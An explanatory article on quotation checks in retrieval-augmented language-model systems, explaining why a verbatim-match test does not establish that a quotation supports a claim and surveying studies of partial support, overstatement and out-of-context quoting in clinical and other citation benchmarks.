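# Verified quotations and citations that mislead

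## What a quotation check proves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that are sometimes false. One common remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program fetches passages from a collection, such as a set of medical guidelines or a law firm's case files, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model can then cite those passages. But if it cites a whole guideline, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence, so some developers ask the model to copy that sentence word for word beside the claim.

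Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind for clinicians in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026). After each medical claim, the model cites a section of a practice guideline and quotes a short passage from it, so that a doctor or nurse can judge the claim without opening the guideline. Researchers at DeepMind had already trained a model called GopherCite to answer with quotations in 2022.

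Another advantage of quotations is that a program can check them. A *quotation check* is a program that tests whether quoted words occur in a named source, usually by string matching, and a *verified quotation* is one that has passed. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, ran a check over 5.4 million quotations in a database of plants and animals in about eleven minutes. Nobody has to read anything, and two people who run the same program on the same texts get the same result. The program does not test *support*, which is whether the quoted text, read in its context, establishes the claim. The word "verified" can therefore mislead, because a reader will easily take it to apply to the claim.

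### How the check works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a simple quotation check for the debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In these debates, two models argue for opposing answers about a story that the judge cannot read.

1. The debater puts quoted words between tags, and the program extracts whatever lies between them. Anything the debater leaves outside the tags goes unchecked.
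2. The program normalises the quotation and the story, which here means converting both to lower case and stripping out the punctuation.
3. It searches the normalised story for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string.
4. It marks the quotation as verified if the search succeeds and as unverified if it fails.

Write $q$ for the quotation, $s$ for the source and $N$ for the normalisation. Then

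$$\text{the check passes} \iff N(q) \text{ is a substring of } N(s),$$

where "substring" means that some strings $a$ and $b$, either of them possibly empty, give $N(s) = a\,N(q)\,b$. The formula has two inputs, the quotation and the source. The claim is not one of them, so replacing the claim with its exact opposite cannot change the result.

Variants of the check differ mainly in what they search. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) searches a whole corpus instead of a single source. It also defines a graded score, the share of a text's overlapping 25-character sequences that occur somewhere in the corpus. Like the single-source check, this score does not take into account the claim that the quotation is meant to support.

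### Fabricated quotations

The check is useful because it catches invented words. Steven Rosenbaum wrote his book *The Future of Truth* with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The Indian Express' *Traces of AI embedded quotes found in famous fan-fiction writer’s book*, relaying New York Times reporting, put the number of misattributed or fake quotations at more than half a dozen. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, later counted 26 that did not hold up, in a text that had been through five editorial rounds. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the New York Times itself printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as though he had spoken it. The summary may well have been fair to his views, but he had not used those words, and a search of his speeches would correctly have failed to find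 them.

A search can show only whether a quotation appears in the text searched. One of Rosenbaum's false quotations was a passage about AI as a mirror, credited to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Failing to find it in one of her books would not prove that she never said it. Swisher settled the matter by denying that she had.

Writers can also misuse a source without inventing words. Charlotin's database of court filings that contain AI errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts false quotations separately from misrepresented authorities. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York court fined lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. String matching catches the false quotation, but a lawyer who quotes a real opinion accurately and then misdescribes what the court decided will always pass.

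### When the check gets the words wrong

A failed quotation check does not prove that the quotation was fabricated. The clearest figures on how often the check errs come from *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how readily language models help professionals breach their own codes of ethics. A *judge model*, a language model that gives the verdict, reads each answer and, when it finds a violation, must copy out the fragment that shows it.

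Anichkov and colleagues searched the answers for 1,343 of these fragments, and a strict match found 62.3% of them. In 288 of the failures, the judge model had copied the words but dropped the markdown (the asterisks and similar symbols that produce bold type and headings). It had shortened or reordered another 133, and the remaining 85 did not occur in the answer at all. Ignoring markdown raises the match rate to about 84%, and also counting the shortened or reordered fragments raises it to 93.7%, slightly below the 95% threshold the researchers had set. So roughly five in six of the fragments that failed the strict match were in the answer in some form.

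A program can also miss a quotation because it searches in the wrong place. About a tenth of the quotations in Wang's database failed to match, and more than a third of those failures concerned one trait, a species' status under the treaty on trade in endangered species. The model had taken that evidence from a separate field of the database, but the program searched only the prose descriptions. Other failures came from the storage format, which puts a backslash before each quotation mark, so a perfectly copied passage containing a quotation mark no longer matches.

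The matching rule matters more for some models than for others. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, 99.5% of the quotations from Claude Opus 5 matched character for character, so normalisation could add almost nothing. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 44.8% matched exactly. Another 23.9% matched after normalisation, which ignores differences in capitals, dash styles, reference markers and the like. Haiku therefore appears to misquote about 55% of the time under the exact rule and about 31% under the normalised one.

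Legal quotations are also harder to check because the conventions for honest quotation allow changes to the text. A lawyer who begins a sentence with words from the middle of a judge's sentence writes "[W]here" for "where", and a search for the bracketed word in the judgment will fail. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) instructs a model to leave such a word out of the search, and to accept an ellipsis only as a mark of omitted text. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian statutes, the model that wrote the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and skipped the text between, which is a normal way to quote a statute. A plain substring search would have classed these quotations as fabricated, so the checking program accepts separate fragments if each occurs verbatim in the act.

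Every such allowance lets something else in. Khan and colleagues strip all punctuation, which is harmless in a short story, but in a medical text it turns 3.5 mg into 35 mg, and a quotation with a tenfold dosing error would pass. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether a paper's ideas are new, replaces the substring test with a score. The program looks in the source for pieces of the quotation, or "anchors", and counts an anchor as found when at least 60% of its words match. If the anchors lie close together, the score is

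$$0.7 \times (\text{average match of the found anchors}) + 0.3 \times (\text{share of anchors found}),$$

and anything above 0.6 is a pass. A quotation whose anchors all matched at the bare minimum would score $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.72$. It would pass with two words in five wrong, and one of the five could be "not".

Allowing ellipses is riskier than it looks, too. Here is an invented source, a few lines from a report on an imaginary drug:

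> In the first trial the drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50. The second trial, which was larger, found no effect. Critics had claimed that the drug is safe for all adults; our data do not support this.

The quotation "the drug lowered blood pressure … for all adults" satisfies the rule that Zhang and colleagues use for ellipses, because both fragments occur in the source, in that order, and each is longer than ten characters. But the source contains no such finding. Few of the quotations in their study needed that rule. A stricter program can refuse all quotations with ellipses, but it would also refuse accurate ones.

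### How little a pass establishes

Suppose, then, that the program makes no mistakes about the words. A text of $n$ words contains $n - k + 1$ sequences of $k$ consecutive words. For a story of 5,000 words, which is roughly the length of the stories that Khan and colleagues used, the number of sequences between 5 and 50 words long is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{50} (5000 - k + 1) = 228{,}781.$$

Every one of these quotations passes the check for any claim, even a claim about another story. Most would be useless to someone defending a false claim, but that person needs only one or two that sound right. Khan and colleagues recommend these stories for debate experiments partly because the stories contain many quotations that make a wrong answer look true.

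A minimum length excludes the least informative matches. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that accepts a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters. *Quote Verification*, a feature of Eve's product for lawyers, skips anything under 20 characters because short phrases turn up throughout a set of documents. That is sensible, but it excludes phrases like "critical factor", which can be exactly what a lawyer needs to quote from an opinion. A quotation that meets the minimum may also still be irrelevant to the claim.

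The people who build these systems mostly know this. Wang writes that a substring match doesn't prove that the quotation supports the recorded value or that the value is correct. Wang tested support separately by reading 100 records, and the quotation supported the value in all of them. Those records are about as easy to check as possible, because each pairs a single trait with a short phrase, and only one person read them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, prompts a model to confirm that the quoted language appears on the cited page and then to decide separately whether that page supports the specific claim or merely concerns the same topic.

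### Four ways for a real quotation to mislead

A fabricated quotation, such as "the drug lowered blood pressure in women", fails a check against the invented drug report. The quotations below pass even the strictest rule anyone uses, because each is verbatim and unbroken.

A report might support the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 50 with the quotation "the drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50". The quotation establishes the claim for men but not for women. This is *partial support*, where the text establishes some points of the claim but not others. *Full support* would require it to establish every point. An attentive reader can spot the problem without opening the source, by comparing "men" with "adults". This is also the gap that researchers have measured most directly, using *attribution evaluations*, which estimate how often the sources cited for a statement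 support it. The scorer may be a person, a judge model or an *entailment model*, which is trained to classify whether one text implies another.

Now suppose the claim is that the drug is safe for all adults, and the quotation is "the drug is safe for all adults". The two match word for word, but the full sentence in the report attributes the statement to critics and rejects it. *Quoting out of context* means repeating words exactly while omitting surrounding text that changes their meaning. Readers can detect it only by opening the source, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* assigns this work to a second model, an auditor, which must confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim before the finding counts.

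In the next example, the claim is that trial evidence shows the drug lowers blood pressure in men under 50, and the quotation is the whole first sentence of the report: "In the first trial the drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50." That sentence means what it appears to mean, but the next one describes a larger trial that found no effect. Including the larger trial doesn't change what the first sentence means, but it does change how much anyone should conclude from it. This is *cherry-picking*, presenting the evidence that favours a claim and omitting relevant evidence against it. The omission is easy to find in three lines of text, but in a real literature the larger trial may be in a different paper, and a reader who opens the cited source will find nothing wrong with it.

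The last gap remains even when the quotations fully support the claim and nothing relevant is missing. Suppose a model writes that one trial found lower blood pressure in men under 50 and that a larger trial found no effect, and it quotes the report's sentences on both. The model may still have produced the claim from its training data and then picked out matching sentences to put beside it. *Citation faithfulness* means that the model relied on the cited passage when it produced the claim, which is distinct from whether the passage supports the claim. This distinction doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the report supports the claim. It does matter to a hospital that plans to replace the report with a newer one and expects the answers to change accordingly. Readers can't tell whether the model relied on the passage, because the claim, the quotation and the source look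 the same either way. To test this, someone has to alter the source and run the model again to see whether the claim changes.

### A faithful quotation of a false source

A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. Suppose that the monitors in the first imaginary trial were faulty and the drug had done nothing. The sentence about men under 50 would still occur in the report and still support the claim that the drug lowered their blood pressure in that trial, but the claim would be false. Whether the sentence occurs depends only on the report's text, whether it supports the claim depends on what the text and the claim say, and whether the claim is true depends on what the drug did. A claim can likewise be true without support from its source. The drug may be safe for every adult, for example, even though the report doesn't establish that.

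Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a claim in their clinical system can be fully supported and still be wrong because the guideline behind it is out of date. Their collection includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A passage quoted from the older guideline would pass the check even if the newer one had changed the advice.

Wang's database is a more extreme case because a language model wrote the source text. A Qwen model wrote descriptions of some 410,000 species, and a different model extracted traits from them, including whether a species is toxic to pets, with a quotation for nearly every trait. If the Qwen model wrongly described a plant as harmless to cats, the second model could copy that sentence exactly, and the quotation would pass the check. The database would then contain a fully supported entry that could lead a reader to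 expose a cat to a deadly plant.

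## Quotations that support only part of the claim

Counting the quotations that only partly support their claims requires a rule for deciding what a source supports. Today's rules come mainly from two papers. One gave human annotators a standard, and the other adapted that standard for automatic scoring.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out a standard that they call *attributable to identified sources*. Suppose a system produces a sentence $s$ at time $t$ and points to some passages $P$. The sentence is attributable to $P$ if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement

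$$\text{“According to } P,\ s\text{”},$$

taking $s$ as of time $t$. The time matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

Chatbots often give replies that can't be checked out of context. In the paper's running example, a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." The standard therefore applies to what the reply means in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. If the meaning is unclear even in context, the reply fails without being checked against the source.

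The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. A listener would still accept the "according to" statement because the subtraction is trivial, so a source can support a claim without using the same words. How much a listener may add is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical edition. Sensible people can disagree about such a case, so five annotators judged each example and the majority decided.

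The annotators answered yes or no to whether the source fully supported *all* of the information. They answered no if even one detail was altered or if the wording misled by leaving out important context. Partial support therefore counted the same as no support. The standard doesn't cover whether the source itself is right.

The definition also doesn't specify how large $P$ should be, so it could be a sentence, a section or an entire guideline. The claim about Harrison's age is supported if $P$ is the whole Wikipedia paragraph, but not if $P$ is only the sentence with his date of birth. Studies that choose different sizes for $P$ can report very different support rates for the same answers.

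### Citation recall and citation precision

Trained annotators are slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an entailment model in a benchmark called ALCE. The system under test retrieves passages of 100 words, writes an answer and cites up to three passages for each sentence. The entailment model takes some passages $p$ and a sentence $s$, and outputs $\phi(p,s)=1$ if the passages imply the sentence and 0 otherwise.

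*Citation recall* measures whether a sentence's citations support it. If $C_i$ is the set of passages cited for sentence $s_i$, then

$$\text{recall}(s_i)=1 \iff C_i\neq\emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C_i,s_i)=1,$$

where the model reads all the passages in $C_i$ together. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* penalises citations that contribute nothing. A passage $c$ in $C_i$ is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence alone and the other passages support the sentence without it:

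$$\phi(c,s_i)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i\setminus\{c\},\,s_i)=1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

In an example with three invented passages, passage 1 gives Harrison's date of birth, passage 2 gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and passage 3 identifies Harrison as the Beatles' lead guitarist.

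| Sentence in the answer | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| The album came out in November 1968 and sold well in America. | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrison played lead guitar in the Beatles. | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The top sentence needs both dates, so removing either passage 1 or passage 2 leaves it without full support. Removing passage 3 doesn't affect the support, and its citation scores 0. The answer's recall is $2/3 \approx 67\%$, and its precision is $3/5 = 60\%$.

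These formulas can give no credit for partial support, as the sentence about sales shows. Passage 2 supports the release date but not the sales, so the sentence scores 0, the same as if it had cited an unrelated passage. The precision formula would also class Harrison's date of birth as irrelevant if the top sentence cited another passage that stated his age, because the sentence would no longer need the date. The human annotators who checked ALCE gave credit to any citation that at least partly supported a fully supported sentence. They put ChatGPT's precision on one set of questions at 76.6%, against 74.4% from the entailment model, and Gao and colleagues attribute the model's lower precision scores to its inability to detect partial support.

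In 2023, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% on factual questions answered from Wikipedia and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions answered from the wider web. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Llama 3.1 70B when it cites passages for its own answers. When a much smaller Granite model with a specially trained add-on chose the citations for the same answers, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%.

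A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result as its answer and citing it. ALCE catches this by separately testing whether the answer is fluent and correct. But any measure of support favors models that claim little beyond what they quote, so it is risky to use one to compare models that write in different styles.

### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues cite both of these methods as forerunners of their clinical study, and they treat partial support as a separate verdict. Their source text comes from three American Heart Association guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol and preventing heart disease, and from the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a request for a fact, a case about a particular patient, and a question about how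 to discuss the options with a patient. One case asks how to classify a blood pressure of 145/90 in a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a history of obesity.

The test conditions favour the models, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4o mini wrote every question from the guidelines, so each one has an answer there. One model selected the relevant sections in advance, and all fourteen models under test received the same selection, so none had worse search results than another. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim. The evaluation then had four stages.

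1. **Claim.** A program strips out the citations and splits the answer into sentences, and a judge model keeps the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 made 658 of them.
2. **Citation.** A claim passes if it has a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it. Opus 5 cited something for 98.0% of its claims.
3. **Verbatim match.** The quotation must pass a quotation check against the cited section. All of Opus 5's quotations did, so the figure stayed at 98.0%.
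4. **Support.** A judge model reads the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and decides whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it. It may count only the quotations as evidence. They fully supported 244 of Opus 5's claims, or 37.1%.

GPT-5.4 had almost the same result at the third stage, 98.3%, but its quotations fully supported only 75.6% of its claims. The table gives each model's results as percentages of all its claims. It also includes results from two follow-up experiments, one with a stricter prompt and one in which a judge model searched for the missing evidence.

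| Model | Claims | With a verified quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, stricter prompt | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 90.0 |
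| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 78.6 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 522 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 68.7 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 46.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 47.7 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 631 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 43.3 |
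| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 29.3 |

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attached a verified quotation to about 98% of their claims, but the share of claims that the quotations fully supported was more than twice as large for DeepSeek. A developer who ran only a quotation check would see hardly any difference between the two models.

The three weakest models failed mostly because many of their claims were counted as having no citation, so there was no support to check. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where each could count for only one claim. Letting a citation reach back over five claims raises the share of its claims with a citation from 49.6% to 86.3%. This more lenient count doesn't help the reader, who still has to work out which quotation belongs to which sentence.

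Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one verified quotation. The verdicts were full support for 3,902 of these claims (55%), partial support for 3,027 (43%), no support for 118 (under 2%) and contradiction for two. So when verified quotations in this study did not fully support a claim, they nearly always supported part of it.

### What the quotations leave out

In one answer about a pregnant patient, Opus 5 recommends counselling her about taking low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily, from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. The quotation beside this claim covers the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

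Zhang and colleagues call this an *unsupported addition*, meaning that the claim includes a point on which the quotation is silent. It accounts for 2,725 of the 3,145 claims that fell short without being contradicted, or 87%. In the remaining cases the quotation does make the point, but the claim overstates it. The aspirin advice can illustrate each kind of overstatement, with invented wording for the guideline:

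- *Inflated strength* (293 claims). The guideline allows that a doctor may consider aspirin, and the claim is that the doctor should prescribe it.
- *Inflated scope* (115 claims). The guideline recommends aspirin for pregnant women at high risk, and the claim recommends it for all pregnant women. If the claim instead recommended it for pregnant women over 40, that would be an unsupported addition, because the quotation contains nothing about them.
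- *Association turned into cause* (12 claims). The guideline reports that women who took aspirin developed preeclampsia less often, and the claim is that aspirin prevented it.

When a claim both overstates one point and adds another, the judge model records only the overstatement, so the count of additions is, if anything, too low.

The detail that an answer adds may well be correct, but it can also be the one that somebody acts on. A nurse who reads the aspirin answer, for example, needs to know when the patient should start. In another of the paper's examples, GLM-5.2 names two statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and gives a dose range for each and the percentage reduction to expect. Its quotation includes the drugs' names and which patients should get them, but not the doses or the percentage.

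Overstatement is rarer and probably harder to notice. A reader who compares the claim with the quotation is more likely to spot an extra date than "should" in place of "may consider". This substitution also changes the medical advice, because guidelines are partly meant to convey how strong a recommendation is. Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation in 40 claims, more than any other model.

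### The judge model and the length of the claims

All of these counts come from a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the fourteen models tested. To check it, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. On this sample, the judge agreed with the two authors about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.853 between the authors, 0.858 between the judge and one author, and 0.810 between the judge and the other.

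When the annotators disagreed with the judge, though, they always rated the support higher. Both accepted all 30 of its verdicts of full support, but of its 30 verdicts of partial support, one annotator raised four to full support and the other raised five. If the same proportion held for Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 45 to 47%. Thirty verdicts spread over fourteen models are a weak basis for a correction, but they suggest the judge is somewhat strict.

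Changing the judge changes the scores but leaves the models in much the same order. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, 39% of Opus 5's quoted claims are fully supported, compared with 76% of GPT-5.4's. With Grok 4.3, the harshest judge, the figures are 30% and 64%. Scores also vary by chance between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran everything three times, and Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. Their headline figures come from the first run, which was Opus 5's worst, but even its best run was far below GPT-5.4's lowest score of 75.6%.

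A fairer objection is that Opus 5 writes longer sentences. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and a sentence with five details needs more evidence than one with two. The researchers therefore compared claims of similar length.

| Length of claim | Opus 5, fully supported | GPT-5.4, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% of 108 | 81.0% of 195 |
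| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% of 202 | 76.4% of 178 |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% of 335 | 72.1% of 154 |

Both models' quotations fully support longer claims less often, but GPT-5.4 does better than Opus 5 at every length. Overall, quotations fully supported 77% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims and 38% of Opus 5's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short, medium and long claims as GPT-5.4, with its own success rate at each length, its figure would have been about 45%, so length explains roughly a sixth of the difference.

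Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted an average of about 1.2 characters for every character of a quoted claim, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations fully supported almost twice the share of its claims. Short quotations alone therefore don't explain Opus 5's lower share. Opus 5 may tend to combine details from several parts of a guideline in one sentence and then quote only some of those parts, but the averages don't show whether it does.

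### Looking for the missing evidence

The prompt may have caused some of the shortfall, because it asked for a short passage. Zhang and colleagues changed only that instruction, asking instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim. The quotations became about 27% longer. Among claims with a verified quotation, the share with full support rose for every model, by an average of 11 percentage points.

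The share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, a gain of 17 points, or 13 when compared with the average of its three earlier runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash's share barely changed, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell because it attached verified quotations to fewer of its claims. A better instruction evidently helps, but Opus 5 still left nearly half its claims without full support.

A search for the missing evidence had a much larger effect. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, a judge model received the claim and every guideline section that the original model had read. The judge had to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, and a program checked that the copied words appeared in those sections. The search succeeded for 316 of Opus 5's 345 eligible claims, which raised its total with full support from 244 to 560 of 658 (85.1%). The same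 search raised GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap between the two models shrank from more than 38 points to less than 8.

About 37% of Opus 5's claims pass the "according to" test if $P$ is the quotation, and about 85% of the same claims pass if $P$ is everything the model had read. So when a quotation in this study supported only part of a claim, the guidelines usually supported the whole claim, and the model had failed to quote enough of them. This doesn't show that the model took the missing detail from the guidelines, since the detail could have come from its training.

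The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because it depends on a judge model's verdict that the new passages support the whole claim. The 70 hand-labelled claims tested the judge's verdicts on the original quotations, but not its success in finding new passages. If the judge sometimes copied out a passage that was on topic but didn't support the whole claim, the true figure is lower.

Of the 98 claims that remained, 13 had no verified quotation, two had quotations that did not support them at all, and the search found nothing for another 29. The other 54 overstated their quotations, and the search did not try to find more support for them. A system could repair most of Opus 5's additions by attaching another passage, perhaps in a second pass after the answer is finished. But a claim that turns "may consider" into "should" has to be changed, because more text from the guideline will not repair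 it.

Knowing that most of the missing evidence exists is only moderately reassuring to a clinician, because the aspirin answer looks the same whether the guideline mentions the twelfth week on the next line or nowhere. The clinician has to open the guideline to find out.

### When the source does not contain the answer

The search worked so well partly because the guidelines were certain to contain an answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested models on records that often contained no answer. The study examined how much an outsider can infer about a firm's private affairs from its public records. It used sixteen invented firms, each with a generated record of filings, job advertisements, interviews and similar documents, and 128 questions, such as whether the firm was preparing to raise money. Four language models received each firm's whole record, with instructions to answer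 only from it, quote exactly and decline when the evidence was insufficient.

Among answers in which every quotation was verbatim, Al Ameen found that 49% were right for Gemma 4, 50% for Mistral Medium 3.5, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These percentages exclude answers that the scoring program could not mark as right or wrong. Counting those as not right would lower the range to 39% to 56%.

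The quotations often failed to establish even the right answers. An audit compared each right answer with the complete records that the model had cited, a more generous test than using the quotation alone. Those records established 65% of Gemini's right answers, 30% of Gemma's, 27% of Mistral's and only 3% of Llama's.

On many of the questions, a model that answered "no" and attached a real sentence would often be right without evidence for its answer. Most firms are not about to be bought and are not under investigation, so "no" is usually correct, but firms do not announce that they are not being bought. In one case, the answer was that the firm was not preparing to raise money, and the cited sentence was about last year's accounts.

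Al Ameen next added 64 articles and interviews that stated many of the answers in plain prose. The share of correct answers that the cited text established rose to 90% for Gemini, 74% for both Mistral and Gemma, and 48% for Llama. Because the models and instructions had not changed, much of the earlier failure came from information missing from the records.

This helps to explain why partial support looked fairly harmless in the clinical study. When a document contains the answer, a model will usually make a claim that the document supports, even if it quotes too little. When the document doesn't contain the answer, the same model may guess and quote the nearest relevant sentence. A quotation check passes both answers. A hospital that loads four guidelines and lets its staff ask about anything should expect more of these guesses than Zhang and colleagues found.

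Al Ameen, the study's sole author, compares the models with his own tool, which computes each answer from extracted text by fixed rules. Of the certified answers that the scoring program could judge, 93% were right, but the tool certified fewer than 3% of all possible answers. Computing an answer from real words does not guarantee that they support it, either. When asked for a firm's headcount, an earlier version of the tool found the sentence "Revised salary letters are going out to around 400 of the team" and answered 400, but the firm had 450 employees. The tool read the sentence correctly but treated part of the team as all of it, which is inflated scope even though no language model was involved.

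### Whole web pages and human authors

Most citations come without a quotation, and evaluators then compare the claim with a whole page or article. SourceCheckup, an audit that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, does this for the web pages that language models cite when they answer medical questions. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a judge model found that half or more of the responses lacked full support. That sounds worse than the 85.1% for Opus 5 after the search, but SourceCheckup's figure counts whole responses, and one unsupported statement is enough to spoil a response. If each statement has an 85% chance of full support and a response contains four independent statements, then

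$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52,$$

so about half of the responses would fail. The two results could describe models of similar reliability. Web citations can also fail before the question of support arises: Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimate that 3 to 13% of the web addresses that models cite never existed, depending on the model.

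Human authors make the same kind of mistake. In research on medical journals, a "quotation error" is a reference that fails to support the claim it follows. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.5% to 32.4%. It separately estimated major errors at 11.9% and minor errors at 11.5%. Error rates varied widely between studies, and the lowest was 6.7%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gathered 46 studies covering 32,000 quotations or references, on the premise that such errors may still be a significant problem.

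The figure most comparable to that 25.4% is the 15% of Opus 5's claims that still lacked full support after the search. The 63% that lacked full support before the search is not comparable, because Opus 5 got credit only for the words it quoted, whereas a journal article's reference points to a whole paper and the article's author gets credit for anything in it. The 15% is lower than the human figure, but Opus 5 had a much easier task because it was given the relevant sections and a model, not a person, looked for the evidence. The comparison is too loose to show that the model cites better than doctors do, but it does show that unsupported citations are not peculiar to language models.

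## Quotations that mean something else in context

When a quotation in the clinical study supported only part of its claim, more text from the guidelines usually supported the rest. Some quotations have the opposite problem: they seem to establish the claim when read alone, but the claim fails once someone reads the surrounding sentences.

Such a claim passes the "according to" test if $P$ is the quotation and fails it if $P$ is the whole document. Write $q$ for the quotation, $D$ for the document and $c$ for the claim. A perfect entailment model would then output

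$$\phi(q,c)=1 \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(D,c)=0.$$

Added context can undo a conclusion drawn from a quotation, even though an extra premise never undoes a conclusion in deductive logic. Quoted words become a premise only once the reader knows who asserts them and what they are about, and both can depend on text outside the quotation. In the invented drug report, for instance, only the critics assert that the drug is safe for all adults.

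The judge model in the clinical study used only the quotations to rate claims, so some claims it rated as fully supported could rest on words quoted out of context.

### Where the missing context is

New Line Cinema advertised its 1995 thriller *Se7en* with the words "a small masterpiece", from Owen Gleiberman's review in *Entertainment Weekly*. Gleiberman had given the film a B-minus, and the phrase described its credit sequence. The words appear unbroken in the review, so they would pass a quotation check, but the rest of the sentence would reveal the problem. A quotation can also separate a pronoun from its referent. In a company's annual report, "It was recalled after three fires" might refer to a rival's battery introduced a paragraph earlier. The missing context can be much further away in a contract, where a term like "the Property" is often defined on the first page.

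A dropped negation is usually close to the quoted words. Someone who quotes "the bridge is unsafe" from "we found no evidence that the bridge is unsafe" has left out the start of the sentence. Qualifications are often one sentence away. In evidence to the House of Commons, the British Homeopathic Association reported a paper's conclusion that there is "some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". The paper immediately adds that this evidence is weak and that the better studies were more likely to be negative. A condition can also be in a heading, which may be several pages above the quoted words. If a section of a guideline is titled "Patients with kidney disease", every recommendation in it is for those patients.

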